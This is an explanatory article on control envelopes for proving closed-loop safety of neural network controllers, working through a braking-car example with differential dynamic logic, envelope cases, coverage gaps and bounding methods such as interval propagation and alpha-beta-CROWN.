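# Control envelopes for neural network controllers

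## The controller, its control loop and the notation

A neural network controller is a trained neural network that steers a physical system such as a car or an aircraft. At regular intervals it receives a measurement of the system's state and returns a command, which the system follows until the next measurement. A control envelope describes such a controller as a set of cases, each pairing a region of states with the commands for that region. Researchers in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically, use envelopes to show that a controller keeps its system safe for as long as it runs. With an envelope, they don't need a single proof that handles every weight of the network and the laws of motion together.

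The controller is a function u = nn(x). The state x is a list of numbers, such as distances and speeds, and the command u is usually one number or a choice from a few options. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) lists aerial navigation, autonomous vehicles and legged robots as safety-critical fields where such controllers are common. The time between calls varies widely. ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, calls one of 45 small networks once a second to turn the relative position, headings and speeds of two aircraft into one of five advisories (Bak and Tran, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, 2022). The system originally kept its advice in a large lookup table, which the networks compress by a factor of 1000. The antibiotic controller in *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) runs every 12 hours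 and computes a dose from the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age, weight and blood concentration of the drug.

The command stays fixed between two calls to the controller. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) uses a constant sampling period. The controller reads the state at the start of each period and holds its output until the end. Mitsch's model in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* allows intervals of any length up to a bound T, so T is the longest time the system can run on an old command. T does not limit the number of intervals, so a trip may last for hours even when T is one second.

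### What a ReLU network computes

Most networks in this field are ReLU networks. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants and applies ReLU to every component of the result. The output layer does the same without the ReLU. Each component of a hidden layer is called a neuron. A neuron is active for a given input if its output is positive, and otherwise it outputs zero.

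The list of active and inactive neurons for that input is its activation pattern, a term used in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025). When the pattern is fixed, each ReLU either passes its argument through or returns zero, so the network reduces to a chain of affine functions (weighted sums plus a constant), which is itself a single affine function. The inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides, because each neuron contributes one linear inequality. A ReLU network is therefore continuous and affine on each region. Different patterns can yield the same affine function; for example, a six-neuron network in the same paper has seven activation regions but only three distinct functions.

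Within one region, exact reasoning about the network takes little more than school algebra. However, *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) points out that the number of regions may grow exponentially with depth. An ACAS Xu network has six layers of 50 neurons, so there are 2³⁰⁰ conceivable activation patterns, although only a small fraction of them can occur. Stargalla and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can count the regions, even for networks with a single hidden layer, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

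### Open-loop checks and closed-loop safety

An open-loop check is a proof about the network's inputs and outputs alone. A typical property for ACAS Xu is that the network commands a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. Tools for proving such properties now scale to large networks because they combine fast bounds on the network's output with systematic splitting of the problem, and run on graphics processors. According to Akinwande and colleagues, tools that analyse the network together with the system's motion do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomy applications.

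An open-loop check omits the physical system. A command changes the aircraft's motion, which changes the network's next input, and a second later the network may issue a different advisory. Closed-loop safety is a property of the network and the aircraft together over time, so the closed loop may still be unsafe even if an input-output property holds at every call to the network.

The clearest evidence comes from Bak and Tran, who tried to prove that the ACAS Xu networks prevent near mid-air collisions under favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their method works backwards from the collision states to check whether any legitimate starting state leads to them, and it usually found such a state in less than a minute. In one of these encounters, the network commands a turn as soon as the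 intruder comes into range, which is the sort of response an open-loop property would require, but the aircraft is too slow to avoid the collision. In another, the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network turns it back. Random testing would be a poor way to find such cases. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, there were about 17 collisions on average with both aircraft at the same altitude, and 0.07 with their altitudes converging. Bak and Tran did obtain a proof for aircraft flying at 1000 to 1200 feet per second, though for a version of the system that rounds the state to a grid before the network runs.

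Other closed-loop tools start from a set of initial states and enclose every state the system can reach after one time interval, then after two, and so on. Each enclosure is slightly too large, and the excess compounds. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) say the resulting guarantees cover seconds rather than minutes or hours, and argue that a cruise control's safety must not depend on the length of the trip. Mitsch accepts that a finite horizon would hardly matter in theory, but finds that in practice it is far too short to draw conclusions about a flight of several hours.

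Open-loop checks are still useful here. Suppose we can prove from the physics that the system stays safe forever if every command meets a certain condition. Checking whether the network meets that condition then involves only its inputs and outputs. Sirman and colleagues divide the work this way for their dosing controller, and Teuber and colleagues do so in general. The physical half of the argument needs a language that combines programs and differential equations.

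### Hybrid programs and the box formula

That language is hybrid programs, which combine discrete control decisions with continuous motion. They are part of differential dynamic logic (dL), which Platzer (2012) sets out in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*. Seven constructs are enough here.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `x := e` | assignment | x takes the value of the expression e at once |
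| `u := *` | arbitrary assignment | u takes any real value whatever |
| `?P` | test | the run continues if P is true; otherwise it does not count |
| `a ∪ b` | choice | either a runs or b runs |
| `a; b` | sequence | a runs, then b |
| `(a)*` | repetition | a runs any number of times, including zero |
| `{x' = f(x) & D}` | differential equation | x follows the equation for any length of time, including zero, while D stays true |

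Several of the constructs allow more than one outcome, and a proof has to cover all of them. For example, in `u := *; ?(0 ≤ u ≤ 5)`, the assignment gives u an arbitrary value and the test discards every run in which u lies outside the range, so u can be any value from 0 to 5. Tests can also be used to write if-statements, as *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) explains. If w is the speed at which a car closes in on another, `(?(w > 0); u := 5) ∪ (?(w ≤ 0); u := 0)` means that the car brakes fully when the gap is shrinking and doesn't brake otherwise. The condition D after the ampersand restricts the motion to states where D holds. A car model in *A Complete Uniform Substitution Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic* (2016) uses v ≥ 0 there, because without it the equation for constant braking would eventually make the car move backwards.

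In this notation the control loop takes one line:

`sys = ( u := nn(x); t := 0; {x' = f(x,u), t' = 1 & t ≤ T} )*`

The network sets u, a timer starts at zero, and the physical system evolves with u fixed for at most time T. Then the cycle repeats. Mitsch also includes inputs that an adversary controls, but the example below does not need them.

A safety claim about the loop has the form

`Init → [sys] Safe`

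Init is a condition on the starting state, and Safe is the condition that must never fail. The square brackets, or box, mean "after every run of". The formula therefore means that if Init is true at the start, Safe is true after every run of sys. This covers every moment of the motion, because the differential equation may stop at any moment and the loop after any number of cycles, which makes every moment the end of some run. However, a program whose tests always fail has no runs, so it satisfies every box formula trivially.

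Mitsch writes Q and P for these two conditions and also for the parts of an envelope; the names Init and Safe avoid the clash. He also notes that putting a network verbatim into the formula usually makes a proof for unlimited time infeasible, so a control envelope replaces nn(x) in the model.

### A car closing in on another

The running example is a simplified form of the adaptive cruise control problem in Teuber and colleagues. One car follows another, which drives at constant speed. The state consists of the gap p in metres and the closing speed w in metres per second, positive when the gap is shrinking. The command u is the braking rate, from 0 up to B = 5 m/s², and the car holds it for up to T = 1 s. The motion obeys

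p' = −w,  w' = −u

and Safe is p > 0.

Under full braking, the closing speed falls to zero in w/B seconds. Its average over that time is w/2, so the gap shrinks by w²/(2B), the stopping distance. For Init we can take p > w²/(2B), which means an emergency stop would still succeed.

Now let the network output some u. While u stays constant, the equations have a simple solution, and after T seconds

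gap = p − wT + uT²/2,  closing speed = w − uT.

The command is acceptable if an emergency stop is still possible from the new state:

p − wT + uT²/2 > (w − uT)²/(2B).

It is enough to check that the margin, p − w²/(2B), is positive at the end of the one-second interval, even though the network may run again earlier. The margin changes at the rate −w(1 − u/B), which is never positive while the gap is shrinking and u is at most B. The margin is therefore smallest at the end of the interval, and if it is positive there, it was positive throughout. Full braking (u = B) makes this rate zero and keeps the margin constant, so a car that starts with a positive margin always has at least one acceptable command.

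The argument requires w to stay non-negative for the whole second. With u at most 5 and T = 1, a closing speed of at least 5 m/s guarantees this. At lower speeds the gap may stop shrinking partway through the second and then widen, so a formula that checks only the end of the second can miss a collision before it. For example, with p = 0.15, w = 1 and u = 2.5, the equations give a gap of 0.40 m after one second. The condition requires 0.225 m, so the command appears acceptable, but the cars touch after 0.2 s. If w reaches zero within the second, the gap is smallest at that moment, and the extra requirement is p > w²/(2u). Teuber and colleagues include this case in their condition.

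At p = 50 and w = 20 the stopping distance is 40 m, so the margin is 10 m. If the car coasts for a second (u = 0), the gap drops to 30 m while the stopping distance is still 40 m, and a collision has become unavoidable. For general u the condition is

30 + u/2 > (20 − u)²/10,

which simplifies to u² − 45u + 100 < 0. The smaller root is about 2.34 and the larger one lies far beyond what the brakes can deliver. Any braking rate above roughly 2.34 m/s² will do for this one second.

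Later sections need a network small enough to examine by hand:

u = 5 − ReLU(5 − ReLU(0.5w − 0.1p)).

It is an illustration made for this text, with weights picked for easy arithmetic, and nobody trained it. It has two hidden layers of one neuron each. Of the four conceivable activation patterns three occur, since the outer neuron is always active when the inner one is not:

- If 0.5w − 0.1p ≤ 0, the inner neuron is inactive and u = 0.
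- If 0.5w − 0.1p lies between 0 and 5, both neurons are active and u = 0.5w − 0.1p.
- If 0.5w − 0.1p ≥ 5, the outer neuron is inactive and u = 5.

At p = 50 and w = 20 the output is 5, well above 2.34. An open-loop check would also confirm the more general property that the network brakes fully whenever the gap is at most 50 m and the closing speed is at least 20 m/s. But this property does not include the stopping distance. At p = 30 and w = 20 the network brakes fully and the cars still collide two seconds later, closing at 10 m/s. No controller could have prevented the collision, because the stopping distance from a closing speed of 20 m/s is 40 m.

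## What a control envelope states

An open-loop property such as "brake fully when the gap is at most 50 m and the closing speed is at least 20 m/s" covers one region of states, whereas a control envelope covers many. Mitsch, writing in 2024, defines an envelope as a hybrid program:

`⋃ᵢ ( ?Pᵢ(x); u := *; ?Qᵢ(x,u) )`

The large ∪ denotes a choice among cases i = 1, 2 and so on. Pᵢ is the input condition, which the state x must satisfy, and Qᵢ is the output condition, which selects the commands. A command u belongs to the envelope at x if Pᵢ(x) and Qᵢ(x,u) are both true for some i, which can be written as a formula without any program. Mitsch writes the controller monitor, the formula that tests a single control decision, in this form. Hellwig and colleagues define an envelope without cases, as a set of pairs of state and command.

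Mitsch reads each case in two directions. Reading from input to output ("what do you do when") gives the commands to expect in a known region, and reading from output to input ("when do you do what") gives the region that corresponds to a known command.

The output condition may depend on the state as well as the command. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that steers a car along a straight road in a crosswind. The network receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's position, x₀ and x₁, and returns a change of velocity u. The paper's condition on the network amounts to an envelope with one case: if both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25, then |u + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25. The permitted commands form an interval 2.5 units wide centred on x₁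 − 2x₀, which shifts as the car moves.

For the braking car of the last section, with B = 5 and T = 1, a small envelope might have three cases:

| Case | Input condition | Output condition |
|---|---|---|
| full braking | p > w²/10 | u = 5 |
| coasting | w ≥ 0 and p > w + w²/10 | u = 0 |
| firm braking | 45 ≤ p ≤ 55 and 18 ≤ w ≤ 20 | 3.63 ≤ u ≤ 5 |

Full braking is acceptable wherever the gap exceeds the stopping distance. Coasting for a second shrinks the gap by w and leaves the stopping distance at w²/10, which gives the condition in the second row. At w = 20, coasting is permitted only if p > 60. In the third row, the smallest gap and the highest speed require the most braking, so checking the corner p = 45, w = 20 is enough. There the condition from the last section becomes 25 + u/2 > (20 − u)²/10, or u² − 45u + 150 < 0. The smaller root is about 3.625, so braking at 3.63 m/s² or more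 suffices throughout the rectangle.

### Safe envelopes and extracted envelopes

The term is older than Mitsch's paper. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *CESAR*, use it for a family of safe controllers, written as a program that leaves some choices open and is safe whichever choices the controller makes. One proof then covers every controller in the family. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, describe this as common practice in dL. Mitsch's definition is wider because his output conditions may also record behavior that a tool has found in a particular network, some of which may be dangerous.

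A safe envelope comes with a proof that the system stays safe whichever permitted command the controller picks. An extracted envelope is derived from a given network and contains everything the network does, safe or not. An extracted envelope remains correct if it includes commands that the network never gives, although it becomes less informative. A safe envelope may forbid harmless commands, but permitting a single dangerous pair invalidates it. The three-case envelope above is safe but rather strict. At p = 70 and w = 20, it permits only braking rates of 0 and 5, although every rate in between would also be safe. Prebet and colleagues recommend permissive envelopes, which allow as many commands as one can prove safe. An envelope with only the full-braking case would also be safe, but only a network that always brakes fully would fit it.

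A three-step argument links the two kinds of envelope. It uses an invariant, which is a condition on states that holds at the start and that every control cycle preserves. For the braking car, the invariant is p > w²/10.

1. In every state of the invariant, the network's command lies in the extracted envelope.
2. In every state of the invariant, each command in the extracted envelope also lies in the safe envelope.
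3. From every state of the invariant, each command in the safe envelope keeps the system safe until the next call and leaves it in the invariant.

The first cycle starts inside the invariant. By steps 1 and 2, the safe envelope permits the network's command, and by step 3, the system is safe during the cycle and ends it inside the invariant. The next cycle starts from there, so the closed loop is safe for any number of cycles. In dL, the network's loop then refines the envelope's loop. The envelope's loop can reach every state that the network's loop can reach, so a box formula that holds for the envelope's loop also holds for the network's. Teuber and colleagues turn this into a soundness theorem.

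Daggitt and colleagues describe this split between two proofs for any condition ψ on functions from states to commands. One proof shows that the network satisfies ψ, and the other shows that every function satisfying ψ keeps the system safe. For the car in the crosswind, the second proof shows that the car never leaves the road if the wind shifts by at most 1 per unit of time and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. This proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so after retraining, only the check that the network satisfies ψ has to run again.

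A check of the network can ignore all states outside the invariant, as Teuber and colleagues note. Prebet and colleagues give the example of a toy car at position p > 0 whose controller sets the velocity v directly. The envelope permits every v with p + Tv > 0. Suppose a network returns v = −p/(2T). The car then covers half its remaining distance to zero in each full period and never reaches it, so the network complies at every positive p. The network would violate the envelope at p = −1, but that state is outside the invariant and the car never reaches it.

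However, a network can be safe even if its extracted envelope does not fit inside the safe one. On the rectangle of the firm-braking case, the output of the example network u = 5 − ReLU(5 − ReLU(0.5w − 0.1p)) ranges from 3.5 to 5, so the tightest extracted envelope with a single case for the rectangle is "u lies between 3.5 and 5". This case allows the command 3.5 at p = 45 and w = 20, where it is too little braking. But the network gives 3.5 only at the opposite corner, p = 55 and w = 18, where the car could safely coast for a second. At p = 45 and w = 20 it brakes fully, and its commands are acceptable everywhere in the rectangle.

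Smaller regions solve the problem here. If we cut the rectangle at p = 50, the network's output lies between 4 and 5 on the half with the shorter gaps, where 3.63 is enough. On the other half it lies between 3.5 and 5, and the worst corner, p = 50 and w = 20, needs only about 2.34, so both halves pass. Teuber and colleagues had a related difficulty with a real collision avoidance network, the one used after the advisory "do not climb". Their linear approximation of the safety condition produced false counterexamples, which they had to remove with an exact check before they could prove the network safe for intruders in level flight.

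### Overlapping cases

A network complies with an envelope at x if some case has both Pᵢ(x) and Qᵢ(x, nn(x)) true. It is tempting to use a different condition: for every i, if Pᵢ(x) is true then Qᵢ(x, nn(x)) is true. This looks like a list of rules for the network to obey. If exactly one input condition holds at x, the two conditions agree, since both then require the output condition of that one case. An if-then-else statement has this form automatically, because its second branch starts with the negation of the first test. Elsewhere they differ:

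| Input conditions true at x | "Some case fits" | "Every applicable case fits" |
|---|---|---|
| exactly one | true if its output condition holds | the same |
| two or more | true if at least one output condition holds | true only if all of them hold |
| none | false | true |

The cases of a safe envelope are permissions, and a controller needs to satisfy only one of them. At p = 70 and w = 20, both the full-braking case and the coasting case apply, so a network that coasts complies. If it had to satisfy both cases, it would have to output 5 and 0 at once, which no network can do.

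The cases of an extracted envelope are usually facts about the network, so where cases overlap, all of them hold. Suppose a tool finds that the example network's output lies between 3.5 and 5 for gaps from 45 to 55 m, and between 4 and 5 for gaps from 40 to 50 m, with closing speeds from 18 to 20 m/s in both cases. At a gap of 47 m, both apply, so the output must lie between 4 and 5. Mitsch's program chooses one case and ignores the other, so it also allows an output of 3.5. The program is still correct, because it includes everything the network does, but it is less precise than the original findings. An envelope can keep that precision if each overlap gets its own case, with the output conditions combined by "and".

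### Gaps and proofs without runs

A gap is a state where no input condition holds. The program has no run from such a state, so a box formula is trivially true there, whatever Safe is.

This can make a useless controller look safe. Remove the full-braking and firm-braking cases from the example, so that only coasting remains: `?(w ≥ 0 & p > w + w²/10); u := 0`. Start at p = 100 and w = 20. The car coasts for a second to 80 m and for another to 60 m. Now the test fails, because it requires more than 60 m, and the loop cannot continue. No run ever brings the gap down to 40 m, even with shorter cycles. So the formula

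`Init → [( ?(w ≥ 0 & p > w + w²/10); u := 0; plant )*] p > 0`

is true, where plant stands for the timer and the equations of motion. A controller that always coasts obeys the only case in this envelope whenever that case applies, and it hits the other car after five seconds. The proof is correct, but it covers only the part of the journey before the gap.

A test anywhere in the model can have this effect. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* describes a safety controller for an automated car that approves a requested acceleration if the car cannot pass an obstacle within one period, even at maximum acceleration. The controller ignores stopping distance. The model of the surroundings picks an obstacle position at the start of each period and tests that the car could still stop in front of it. Consider a car at rest 1 m from an obstacle, with a period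 of 1 s and a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s². The controller approves a request for 1.8 m/s². One second later the car is 0.1 m from the obstacle, moving at 1.8 m/s, and at the assumed braking rate of 3 m/s² it needs 0.54 m to stop. If the obstacle has stayed in place, the test fails and the run is discarded, which leaves only runs where the obstacle has moved out of the way. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL, accepted a proof that the car never passes the obstacle.

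Proving that the model has at least one run that ends safely catches only some of these errors. It excludes a model whose tests contradict each other outright, but the paper shows that a faulty controller can still pass. The coasting envelope would pass too, since a car that starts at 100 m can coast safely for a second. A further proof is needed that the envelope offers a command at every state where the controller may have to act. For its car, the paper requires every state in the invariant to satisfy the test on the surroundings. Hellwig and colleagues build a similar requirement into their main proof rule for envelopes, under which at least one permitted command must exist after each full period. In *CESAR*, Kabra and colleagues require a separate proof that at every state in the invariant, some case applies. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025)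 instead models control as a game between the controller and its surroundings. A controller that fails a test loses the game, so a state with no permitted command counts against it.

A compliance check on the network also exposes states that the envelope doesn't cover. Teuber and colleagues search for a state inside the invariant at which the controller monitor is false for the network's command. With the coasting envelope, p = 60 and w = 20 is such a state. It is in the invariant because p exceeds the 40 m stopping distance, and the monitor is false for every command because no input condition holds. The search therefore reports this state even if the network brakes perfectly there. The search cannot miss an uncovered state that the envelope's own runs reach at the end of a cycle, because an invariant that contains the starting states must also contain every such state. If the monitor instead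 used the table's condition "every applicable case fits", the check would accept the always-coasting network.

### From outputs back to inputs

The phrase "when do you do what" covers two different claims. Let Q be a set of commands and P a set of states.

- The network's output lies in Q only if its input lies in P. Here P is a necessary condition, and it contains the whole preimage of Q, the set of all inputs for which the output lies in Q.
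- If the network's input lies in P, its output lies in Q. Here P is a sufficient condition, and it lies inside the preimage.

At w = 20, the example network coasts (outputs zero) exactly when p ≥ 100. So "the network coasts only if p > 60" is true, and this is required for safety because coasting is dangerous at 60 m or less. The converse, "if p > 60, the network coasts", is false because the network brakes at 3 m/s² when p = 70, but safety does not require it. "If p > 120, the network coasts" is true but does not show that the network is safe, because a network that coasts at every distance also satisfies it. When the situation requires a command, the sufficient condition is the useful one. In the firm-braking rectangle, we want to know that being in the region guarantees enough braking.

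We can check a necessary condition by computing forwards through the network rather than backwards, because "output in Q only if input in P" means the same as its contrapositive, "if the input is outside P, the output is outside Q". For the coasting claim, we bound the output over all gaps up to 60 m at w = 20. The network returns at least 4 m/s² throughout this range, so it never coasts there.

Dethise, Canini and Narodytska proved an extreme claim of this type in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*. They studied Pensieve, a video streaming system whose network has around 110,000 trainable parameters and assigns a probability to each of six bit rates. Earlier work had observed that the network rarely selected one of these bit rates. They showed that no input makes it the most likely choice, so in the terms used here, the necessary condition for that output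 is the empty set. To prove this, they built a forward model of the network, written as linear constraints with some integer variables, and established that no solution puts this output first.

The backward reading also gives compliance a second form when every possible command satisfies exactly one of the output conditions, as when each case stands for one of ACAS Xu's five advisories. Each command then belongs to a single case, so the network complies exactly when, for every i, it gives a command in Qᵢ only if the state lies in Pᵢ. This form also covers gaps, because the network always outputs a command, and at a state where no input condition holds, any command violates compliance.

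### Partial and full specifications

At the start of a project, engineers rarely know both the input conditions and the response for every case. Mitsch calls an envelope with blanks a partial specification and distinguishes two forms. An engineer analysing scenarios supplies the input conditions and leaves the responses open, while one analysing the action space supplies the commands and leaves the scenarios open. Synthesis tools can fill the blanks by deriving safe conditions from the physics, and explanation tools such as Fanoos can fill them by computing descriptions of what a network does.

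The braking example shows how the results differ:

| Given | Sought | Derived from the physics | Read from the example network |
|---|---|---|---|
| gap 45 to 55 m, closing speed 18 to 20 m/s | response | u from 3.63 to 5 | u from 3.5 to 5 |
| coasting, at closing speed 20 m/s | scenario | p > 60 | p ≥ 100 |

In the second row, the network coasts only in states where coasting is permitted. In the first row, the network's range is wider than the permitted one because a single case for the whole rectangle is too coarse.

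Supplying the commands first suits engineers well. Kabra and colleagues observe in *CESAR* that engineers are good at listing the possible control actions, while the exact conditions for using them are much harder to find. Their train example has two actions, accelerating at rate A and braking at rate B, and a blank in front of each. The train is at position p with speed v and must stop before position e. The completed envelope permits braking always, and acceleration only if

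e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B).

The first two terms on the right are the distance the train covers in one period of acceleration, and the last is its stopping distance afterwards. With A = 0, T = 1, B = 5 and v = 20, the right-hand side is 60, the same limit as for coasting in the car example. Because braking is always allowed, the envelope permits at least one action in every state.

An envelope with all its blanks filled is a full specification, which Mitsch passes to a theorem prover. He expects the prover to determine whether the specification covers the full range of inputs and whether all responses are correct. The box formula can establish that the responses are correct but not that every input is covered, as the coasting envelope shows, so coverage needs its own proof.

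If some cases come from the physics and others from the network, the result is at first neither a safe envelope nor an extracted one. The commands in the network's cases must still be proved safe, and the network must still be checked against the cases from the physics. If the proof fails for a case read from the network, the network's commands may be unsafe, or the case may be too coarse. Mitsch suggests splitting the failing region into smaller ones and trying to certify each, which works for the rectangle in the first row.

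### Envelopes and input-output properties

Dethise and colleagues define an ordinary input-output property by a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. Whenever the input satisfies the precondition, the network's output must satisfy the postcondition. Their solver searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies the precondition but produces an output that violates the postcondition. A typical property requires one output to exceed a threshold whenever two inputs lie in given ranges. The firm-braking case has the same form and would be a valid open-loop property by itself.

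Unlike an envelope, however, a collection of properties follows the "every applicable case" pattern, because each property must hold. Adding a property can only make it harder for a network to pass, whereas adding a case to an envelope can only make it easier. An input outside all the preconditions satisfies every property automatically, but an envelope rejects every command at such a state.

In Dethise and colleagues' work, domain experts write properties that describe how the network should behave. A safe envelope instead comes from the system's physics, with a proof that the commands it allows keep the system inside the invariant.

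A list of properties can form the cases of an envelope if their preconditions together cover the whole invariant. At least one property then applies at every state in the invariant, so a network that satisfies all the properties complies with the envelope. If a proof from the physics also shows that every case is safe, the closed loop is safe. One case could be the property "brake fully when the gap is at most 50 m and the closing speed is at least 20 m/s". Full braking is always acceptable within the invariant, which excludes states with too little room to stop, such as p = 30 and w = 20.

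## Which outputs an input region can produce

For a controller with one output, an extracted envelope's output condition for a region is usually an interval of commands. Running the network on sample states cannot establish this interval, because the largest command among a million samples may be below the true maximum. Bounding methods cover every state in the region, and when they are inexact, they make the interval too wide rather than too narrow. They usually take the region as a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input.

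### Interval propagation

The simplest bounding method passes ranges through the network layer by layer. A weighted sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. It is smallest in the opposite case. ReLU never decreases as its argument grows, so applying it to the two ends of a range gives the two ends of the output range.

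The table shows the calculation for the example network, u = 5 − ReLU(5 − ReLU(0.5w − 0.1p)), for closing speeds w from 18 to 20 m/s. The last row gives a braking rate that is enough everywhere in the region.

| Quantity | p from 45 to 55 | p from 45 to 50 | p from 50 to 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5w − 0.1p | 3.5 to 5.5 | 4 to 5.5 | 3.5 to 5 |
| after the inner ReLU | 3.5 to 5.5 | 4 to 5.5 | 3.5 to 5 |
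| 5 minus that | −0.5 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1.5 |
| after the outer ReLU | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1.5 |
| u | 3.5 to 5 | 4 to 5 | 3.5 to 5 |
| sufficient braking | 3.63 | 3.63 | 2.35 |

As in the last section, the proof fails for the whole rectangle but succeeds for each half, even though the network's commands are acceptable throughout. A failed proof is therefore not evidence that the controller is unsafe.

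The intervals in the table are exact because p and w each enter the calculation only once. The proof therefore fails because the case is too coarse, not because the bounds are loose. A tool that reports p = 55, w = 18 as a counterexample to "u is at least 3.63" is correct, even though the network's command is safe at that point.

A proof can also fail because the bounds are loose. Interval propagation treats quantities as unrelated even when they depend on the same input. The car in the crosswind, for example, needs |u + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25 for sensor readings between −3.25 and 3.25. If its network's output u were exactly x₁ − 2x₀, the left-hand side would always be zero. But interval propagation gives a range of −9.75 to 9.75 for both u and 2x₀ − x₁, and adding these ranges shows only that the left-hand side is at most 19.5.

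### Linear bounds

Linear bounds keep this dependence by enclosing each neuron between two straight lines. Suppose a neuron's argument z lies between a and b. If a ≥ 0, the neuron simply passes z on, and if b ≤ 0, it outputs zero, so neither case needs an approximation. If a < 0 < b, the neuron is undecided, and

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ b(z − a)/(b − a)

for any α from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range, and the lower line passes through the origin.

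*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the verification tool α,β-CROWN combines these lines. The tool starts from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. For a lower bound, it replaces each neuron with its lower line if the neuron's weight is positive and with its upper line if the weight is negative. It then substitutes the weighted sum that feeds each neuron, which moves the bound back one layer, and repeats both steps until only the network's inputs remain. The result is an affine function of the state that never exceeds the network's output in the region. An upper bound works the same way with the lines swapped. According to Li and colleagues, one pass takes about as long as computing a gradient during training. The limits a and b can come from interval propagation, but running the same backward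 procedure from the neuron instead of the output gives tighter limits.

In the example, the inner neuron's argument lies between 3.5 and 5.5, so the neuron is always active. The outer neuron's argument z = 5 − (0.5w − 0.1p) lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so this neuron is undecided and its upper line is 0.75z + 0.375. The output is 5 minus the outer neuron, so the lower bound on u uses the upper line:

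u ≥ 5 − (0.75z + 0.375) = 0.875 + 0.375w − 0.075p.

The smallest value of this bound is still 3.5, but the formula also shows where that value occurs. At p = 45 and w = 20, where the car needs 3.63, the bound is 5. The bound is enough to prove the whole rectangle safe without cutting it. If the car brakes at the rate given by the bound, the margin left after one second is p − w + u/2 − (w − u)²/10. With this braking, the margin is a concave function of p and w, so its minimum is at a corner. The margins at the four corners are 5, 10.2, 12.3 and 17.7 m, and braking harder than the bound only increases the margin.

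The upper bound on u depends on α. Setting α = 0 gives u ≤ 5, and setting α = 1 gives u ≤ 0.5w − 0.1p, which is tighter at p = 55, w = 18 and looser at p = 45, w = 20. An extension called α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the best bound. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) point out in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* that interval propagation is the special case in which all the lines are horizontal.

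α,β-CROWN can return the affine bounds themselves as well as the numbers derived from them. They can serve directly as the output condition of an extracted case, in which the permitted interval shifts with the state.

### Splitting the region or fixing neurons

The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the error is −ab/(b − a), or 0.375 in the example. A smaller region narrows the range from a to b, which reduces the error and may keep z from changing sign, making the neuron linear over the region. For gaps from 50 to 55 m, the outer neuron's argument is never negative, so the network computes exactly u = 0.5w − 0.1p and the linear bounds have no error.

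A tool that splits regions has to choose which input to cut. Li and colleagues describe two rules. The simpler one cuts the widest side of the box, which in the example is p. The other multiplies each side's width by the size of that input's coefficient in the lower bound and cuts where the product is largest. Here the products are 0.075 × 10 for p and 0.375 × 2 for w, both 0.75, so the two inputs tie. Cutting at w = 19 does work as well as cutting at p = 50. For closing speeds up to 19 m/s, the network brakes at 3.5 m/s² or more, and 2.5 m/s² is enough. Above that speed, it brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and 3.63 m/s² is enough.

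A verifier can also split on a neuron instead of an input. In one subproblem the undecided neuron is active, which adds the constraint z ≥ 0, and in the other it is inactive, which adds z ≤ 0. In the example, u = 0.5w − 0.1p in the first subproblem and u = 5 in the second. Once every neuron is fixed as active or inactive, the network is affine and only linear constraints remain. An extension called β-CROWN builds the constraints on z into the linear bounds.

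A method is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Interval propagation and linear bounds are sound but incomplete. Splitting on neurons makes them complete for ReLU networks, because there are only finitely many activation patterns. Splitting on inputs also eventually proves the property if it holds with some margin, but may never finish if the output exactly reaches the limit.

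Earlier tools for controllers handled the activation patterns with mixed-integer linear programming, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. Karg and Lucia (2020), in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, give each neuron a variable t that is either 0 or 1. For a neuron with argument z and output h, the constraints are

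h ≥ z,  h ≥ 0,  h ≤ z + Mt,  h ≤ M(1 − t),

where M is a number larger than any value the neuron can take. With t = 0 they force h = z, and with t = 1 they force h = 0. Maximising and minimising the network's output under these constraints gives its exact range. Two years earlier, a tool called Sherlock had reduced the work for the integer solver. As Dutta, Jha and colleagues, in *Learning and Verification of Feedback Control Systems using Feedforward Neural Networks*, describe, Sherlock improves a candidate maximum by cheap local search and asks the solver only whether some input does better by a small amount ε. When the solver finds none, the range is within ε of the tightest one.

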